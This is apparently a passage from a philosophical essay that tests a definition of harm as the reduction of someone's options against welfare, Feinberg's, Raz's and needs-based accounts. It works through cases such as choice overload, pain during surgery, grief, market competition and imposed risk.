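An extra option can hurt someone even when nobody is pressuring him. Rippon imagines a man who calls for an ambulance during a heart attack and has to decide which model of vehicle he wants. Nobody presses him to pick one over another, but he is worse off because he has to think about the choice at all.

Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the milder, everyday version of this. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, supermarket shoppers passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 kinds of jam. Of those who stopped, 30% bought jam when the table had 6 kinds, but only 3% did when it had 24.

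Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 of them, with 5,036 participants, in a meta-analysis. The average effect of having more options was almost zero, though it varied widely between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found a significant effect once they allowed for the circumstances. More options were more likely to cause trouble when the decision was difficult, the options were hard to compare, people didn't know what they wanted, or they wanted to decide with as little effort as possible.

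The two analyses disagree less than they appear to. We would expect an average effect of zero if extra options help in some situations and hurt in others, and the later study tried to identify those situations. Neither analysis supports the claim that people in rich countries have too much choice in general. Most of the experiments also measured what people bought or how they felt shortly afterwards, so they may miss lasting benefits, such as when someone spends an afternoon comparing jeans and is glad of it for years.

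Some shoppers do worse with more to choose from, and the options view can't easily explain why. Suppose a woman looks at 24 jams, gives up and goes home without any, though she could have bought whichever one she liked. If she is disappointed, a welfare theorist can say that the large display harmed her very slightly. But on a simple count, she had 18 more options than she would have had at a table with six jams.

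## Pain that closes no option, and lost options that are no harm

Severe pain is a clear harm, but it often has no effect on what a person can do afterwards. Suppose a prankster wires up a park bench, and Owen gets a violent electric shock when he sits down. It lasts ten seconds and leaves no mark. For the rest of the day he can do everything he could have done without it, so the option-reduction definition seems to imply that the prankster did him no harm.

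### Whether pain always limits action

An options theorist can answer that for ten seconds Owen couldn't eat, read or hold a conversation. Corns (2024) gives this answer some support in *Pain and Suffering*. She argues that suffering is a significant disruption to agency, and agrees with the philosopher Paul Ricœur that it is mainly a reduction in what a person can do. Kauppinen (2019), in *The World According to Suffering*, quotes a similar description from the writer Andrew Solomon, who felt during a severe depression that his mind "was immured" and couldn't expand in any direction.

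This is a good account of depression, but it explains little about Owen's case. A fit of sneezing would also have stopped him from eating, reading and talking for ten seconds, and he would hardly have minded. So even if the shock closed some options, losing them was a very small part of what made it bad. Corns doesn't claim that every pain disrupts agency. On her theory, a pain that disrupted nothing could still hurt, but it would not be suffering.

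We can also imagine a case where pain closes no options. Surgeons often need a patient to lie still, so the anaesthetist gives her one drug to paralyse her muscles and another to make her unconscious. Suppose the second drug runs out during Imogen's operation. For ten minutes she feels every cut and can't move or speak. Then the anaesthetist notices and puts her under again, and when she wakes up she remembers nothing.

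If the drug had worked, Imogen would have been unconscious and unable to do anything. Because it failed, she could at least try to count to a hundred or think about her children, so the mistake left her with slightly more options than she would otherwise have had. Choosing a different baseline doesn't help the definition. She could do far less than an hour earlier, but that would also have been true if the drug had worked. The anaesthetist owed her unconsciousness, which would have left her with no options either. Yet the mistake clearly harmed her, and a welfare theorist can explain the harm simply by pointing to her pain.

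### The option of being free of pain

A defender of the definition might say that Imogen lost the option of being free of pain. Freedom from pain is sometimes an option. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being able to avoid pain that does no good, and a nurse who hides a patient's painkillers takes that ability away. But options are things a person can choose, and Imogen would not have been choosing anything during the operation. She did choose a painless operation when she signed the consent form, but the mistake would have been just as bad if she had arrived unconscious after a car crash and signed nothing.

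If we count freedom from pain as an option anyway, she loses one option whether she feels a scalpel or a dull ache. To explain why the scalpel is worse, we have to value that option by how much pain it spares her.

A better defence relies on the words "less valuable" in the definition. Suppose Owen has a toothache. He can still go to a concert, cook or read, which he would normally rate at 8, 6 and 5, but the toothache takes 4 points off each. His best option is now worth 4 instead of 8, so the toothache is a harm under the definition. But the 4 points measure how bad the toothache is for him, so we had to work out his loss of welfare before we could subtract it from each option. A definition that handles pain this way already contains a welfare account of pain. It can still differ from the welfare view on Ana's insurance job, but that was one of the least convincing cases for the options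 view.

### Grief

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains harm in terms of interests. A person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Loving parents have an interest in how their children's lives go, so someone who maims a child also harms the parents. A stranger who sees it happen may be very upset, but in Feinberg's view this is only unhappiness on the child's behalf, because the stranger's own interests are largely unaffected.

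Grief usually comes with lost options. Feinberg notes that an injured child takes up a parent's money, time and energy, and a parent whose child has died can no longer phone or visit. To separate the grief from these losses, suppose Walter's daughter moved abroad twenty years ago and refuses all contact. He has accepted that she won't change her mind, but he still loves her and likes to think of her being happy. Then a drunk driver kills her. Walter can do everything this week that he could do last week, but it would be absurd to say that the driver had done him no harm.

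Walter wanted her to be alive and well, whether or not he ever saw her again, so a desire theorist can count her death as a loss to him. A hedonist can count his misery. An options theorist could point out that there was always some chance of a reconciliation, but Walter gave up on that years ago, and he isn't grieving over the loss of a tiny chance.

### Infants and animals

Newborn babies can do very little, so pain can remove few of their options. As late as the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthetic. If such an operation had no lasting effects, an options theorist would have to say that it harmed the baby by preventing it from kicking or feeding for an hour. Corns's idea of agency includes biological functions, so she can count disrupted feeding as suffering. But if nurses feed two babies the same milk through tubes and only one baby is in pain, that baby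 is still worse off.

Some experience-based theories of suffering also have difficulty with infants. Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, defines suffering as an unpleasant experience together with a desire for it to stop. He reports the objection that infants and animals can't form desires about their own experiences. Eric Cassell's theory requires even more, since it ties suffering to a perceived threat to oneself as a person. But the operation harmed the baby because it hurt, whichever theory of suffering is right.

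The evidence from animals is more mixed. In *Social Philosophy*, Feinberg imagines a man who buys a remote ranch to torture his own animals to death every evening without disturbing anyone. Feinberg wants the law to be able to stop him, and thinks the most attractive justification is to count the torture as harm to the animals. But people also confine animals, make them work and slaughter them, all of which would be harms if done to human beings. As a compromise, he proposes recognising one "supreme interest" of animals, freedom from cruelly or wantonly inflicted pain, and counting only invasions of that interest as harm.

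For animals, Feinberg counts cruel pain and ignores lost options, which is the reverse of the options view. His compromise may be a practical guide for legislators, but it is an implausible account of what harms an animal. It implies that shutting a horse in a small box for life does not harm the horse if it feels no pain.

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, give the example of a jaguar in a zoo. It probably eats more regularly than a wild jaguar, but they think captivity typically harms it because it can't hunt. An options theorist can agree, at least if hunting counts as something a jaguar could choose to do. So the options view explains the harm of captivity quite well, though it doesn't explain the harm of Doe's beatings.

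### The last seat and the better shop

Renting the last empty flat in a street isn't the only ordinary act that the definition seems to count as a harm. Here are four more:

- Sam buys the last seat for a film, and Tess, who is next in the queue, goes home.
- Ana accepts the museum job, which would otherwise have gone to the runner-up.
- Lena opens a bakery opposite Frank's. Her bread is better, and within a year he has to close.
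- Hannah loses interest in her friendship with Zoe and stops seeing her.

Tess, Frank, Zoe and the runner-up have each lost an option, but few people would say that anyone owes them an apology. These cases are a problem for the welfare view too, because all four are probably worse off. The problem is larger for the options view. When Sam bought the seat, he took an option from everyone in town who could have bought it, but only Tess would have seen the film if he hadn't.

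One response is to accept that these are harms but say that most harms need no justification. *Response to Long and Barr's Comments* notes that Mill thought people could legitimately harm others in the course of rightful activity. His examples in *On Liberty* include passing a competitive examination and succeeding in an overcrowded profession. He thought the losers had a claim only if the winner had used methods such as fraud, treachery or force.

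Some philosophers think losses from fair competition can matter morally. In 2022, Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson each argued that the effects people have on each other through prices are morally problematic in some way, as when Lena's orders make flour more expensive for everyone else. But if all these effects are harms, a legislator can get very little guidance from the harm principle. Feinberg, Raz, and McLeod and colleagues offer three ways to narrow the definition.

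### Feinberg's two conditions

Andrew Jason Cohen's *Harm: An Event-based Feinbergian Account* (2018) defends Feinberg's view that the harm principle should cover only acts that both set back a person's interests and wrong that person.

Tess's evening doesn't meet the first condition. Feinberg thinks a passing desire, such as wanting to go to the cinema, doesn't give a person a stake in anything. A stake requires a deep and stable want that the person can reasonably hope to satisfy, partly through their own efforts. Tess is disappointed, but Sam has not set back any of her interests.

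Frank's bakery easily meets the first condition, since he has built his life around it. So if Lena didn't harm him in Feinberg's sense, it can only be because she didn't wrong him. Feinberg makes a similar point about a person so frail that someone else's sneeze could knock them over. The fall would be a setback, but nobody has a right that other people not sneeze.

Feinberg's answer fits most people's judgments, but it requires a theory of rights. Suppose Lena succeeded by hiring Frank's head baker, who brought Frank's sourdough recipe with him. Frank's shop is as empty as in the original case, and he has the same options. To decide whether Lena harmed him, we have to decide whether he had a right to keep the recipe secret. Cohen accepts that this leaves the boundary of harm uncertain, and even welcomes it, because we then have to reason from clear cases to unclear ones, as courts do. That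 method is sensible, but we would be using it to work out who has wronged whom.

An options theorist could follow Feinberg and define harm as the wrongful reduction of someone's options. This would excuse Sam and Lena, but it still wouldn't count Imogen as harmed, because her anaesthetist wronged her without taking any options away.

### What Frank is owed

Raz measures harm partly by what a person is owed. Lena doesn't owe Frank any customers, so on this approach she doesn't harm him by attracting them.

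But Raz also holds that a government harms people when it fails in its duty to give them an adequate range of valuable options. Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, reads this duty as requiring the state to support minority religions, cultures and art forms as long as some group would benefit, even if smaller groups then receive a disproportionate share of the money. Suppose a new cinema draws the audience away from a town's puppet theatre. If the council refuses to rescue the theatre, it may be harming the people who love puppetry, even though the cinema's owner harms nobody.

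Floyd argues that Raz's own theory of practical reason makes this duty hard to fulfil. Raz thinks that many valuable activities can't be ranked against each other, so reason often leaves people free to follow their own tastes and goals. A voter who loves opera can therefore reasonably decide not to pay for puppets. If most voters do the same, a council that follows their wishes will harm the puppet lovers on Raz's definition, even though the voters have all been reasonable. This may be the right result if people have a claim to such support. But someone who doubts this claim will also doubt that the council has harmed anyone, and the disagreement can't be settled by counting the town's entertainments.

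### Needs and attitudes

McLeod and colleagues try to define harm without relying on rights or duties. They start from absolute needs, which a person can't give up by choice. A hunger striker still needs food, whereas a murderer's need for a weapon disappears when he abandons his plan. On their definition, A harms B if and only if A's conduct causes or prolongs one of two things:

- damage to B that prevents, removes or weakens a power to meet B's needs;
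- conditions around B that interfere with developing or fully using those powers.

For people, the second condition also covers interference with the capacities to judge what is just and to form an idea of a good life, both of which John Rawls thought essential to citizens. Someone could therefore harm a citizen without touching her, by hiding the facts she needs to use these capacities.

McLeod and colleagues mainly want to stop the harm principle from covering offence. Whether a cartoon offends a reader depends on the reader's attitudes, but a broken leg damages a person whatever their attitudes. Their definition also handles ordinary competition well. Tess doesn't need to see a film, and Frank can probably feed and house himself without a bakery. Zoe's case is less clear, because people may need friends, though they rarely need one particular friend.

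But needs don't always match entitlements. Suppose two hikers have snake bites, and the first to reach the clinic gets the only dose of antivenom. She had as much right to it as the other hiker, but she seems to have harmed him, because she has apparently created conditions that stop him from meeting an absolute need. It may be correct to call this a justified harm, but then the definition doesn't tell us which harms need a justification that she can't give.

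It also excludes some losses that most people would call harms. McLeod and colleagues say that vandals can wrong a building's owner without harming them. They also say that a mild, fleeting pain might not be harmful, because it might not interfere with any power to meet one's needs. This is easy to accept about a pinprick, but they would apparently have to say the same about Imogen's pain, which didn't weaken any such power either, since she would otherwise have been unconscious.

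McLeod and colleagues' treatment of unused options is puzzling too. They think laws that stop members of an ethnic minority from travelling freely within a country disrespect even those who would never have left their villages, but don't harm them, because harm requires a causal effect and the laws have none on these people. Yet a villager behind a checkpoint resembles the jaguar behind its fence, since each faces an outside barrier to using an ability. They could reply that a jaguar needs to hunt and these villagers don't need to travel. That would explain the difference, but it would require a list of human needs detailed enough to leave travel out.

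The table compares the approaches, using the counterfactual account for welfare.

| Case | Number of options | Welfare | Wrongful setback to interests | What others owe the person | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imogen wakes during surgery | No harm | Harm | Harm, if the anaesthetist was at fault | Harm | Apparently no harm |
| Sam buys the last seat | Harm to everyone who could have bought it | Slight harm to Tess | No harm | No harm | No harm |
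| Lena's bakery puts Frank out of business | Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm by Lena | No harm, if he can still meet his needs |
| Vandals smash Frank's window | Harm, if the repair leaves him less to spend | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm, if he can still meet his needs |

### Risks that come to nothing

Imposed risk is harder to classify. While Nina sleeps, her flatmate puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at her and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, the flatmate never does it again, and Nina never finds out. Her life goes exactly as it would have otherwise, so on the counterfactual account the flatmate did her no harm, even though the act was appalling.

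John Oberdiek argued in 2012 that imposing a risk on people can reduce their autonomy by closing options they could otherwise have taken safely. He compares this to laying a trap, which removes the option of stepping in that place even if nobody ever does. Suppose a farmer hides a trap on one of ten paths across a field, and a walker takes another path. She gets home safely, but she had nine safe paths instead of ten. Seth Lazar similarly argues that the more people depend on luck, the less control they have over their lives.

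The argument correctly describes what the walker lost, but the loss seems far too small to explain what is wrong with laying traps. If the farmer had put a locked gate across the same path, the walker would also have had nine safe paths, and hardly anyone would object. And if autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, as Raz thinks, nine paths are probably enough.

Oberdiek's argument is even less convincing in Nina's case. She was asleep and had no decision to make. By playing Russian roulette on her, her flatmate risked taking away all her future options but took none of them. We could say that Nina lost the option of sleeping safely that night, but playing Russian roulette on a baby, who can't choose where to sleep, would be no better.

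Claire Finkelstein has defended a different argument, that exposing people to risk harms them by frustrating their desire not to be at risk. But most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. Similarly, a skier who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home. If Nina's desire to avoid risk is of this kind, frustrating it without injuring her does her no harm. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, but what the flatmate did would be just as serious if Nina were not one of them.

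Counting risk as harm also leads to odd totals. Suppose a faulty machine exposes one worker to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance. If the shock is a harm of 100 units and we count each risk in proportion, the risks alone are harms of 50 and 25. If both workers then get identical shocks, their totals are 150 and 125. Finkelstein suggests that the harm of the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so that both totals are 100. But then the shock adds only 50 units of harm for the first worker and 75 for the second.

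A legislator can avoid these problems without ignoring risk. McLeod and colleagues state the first part of the harm principle so that preventing a significant risk of harm is itself a reason for coercion. The state may then punish drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone. It may also punish Nina's flatmate, and the court won't have to identify an option Nina lost while she slept.
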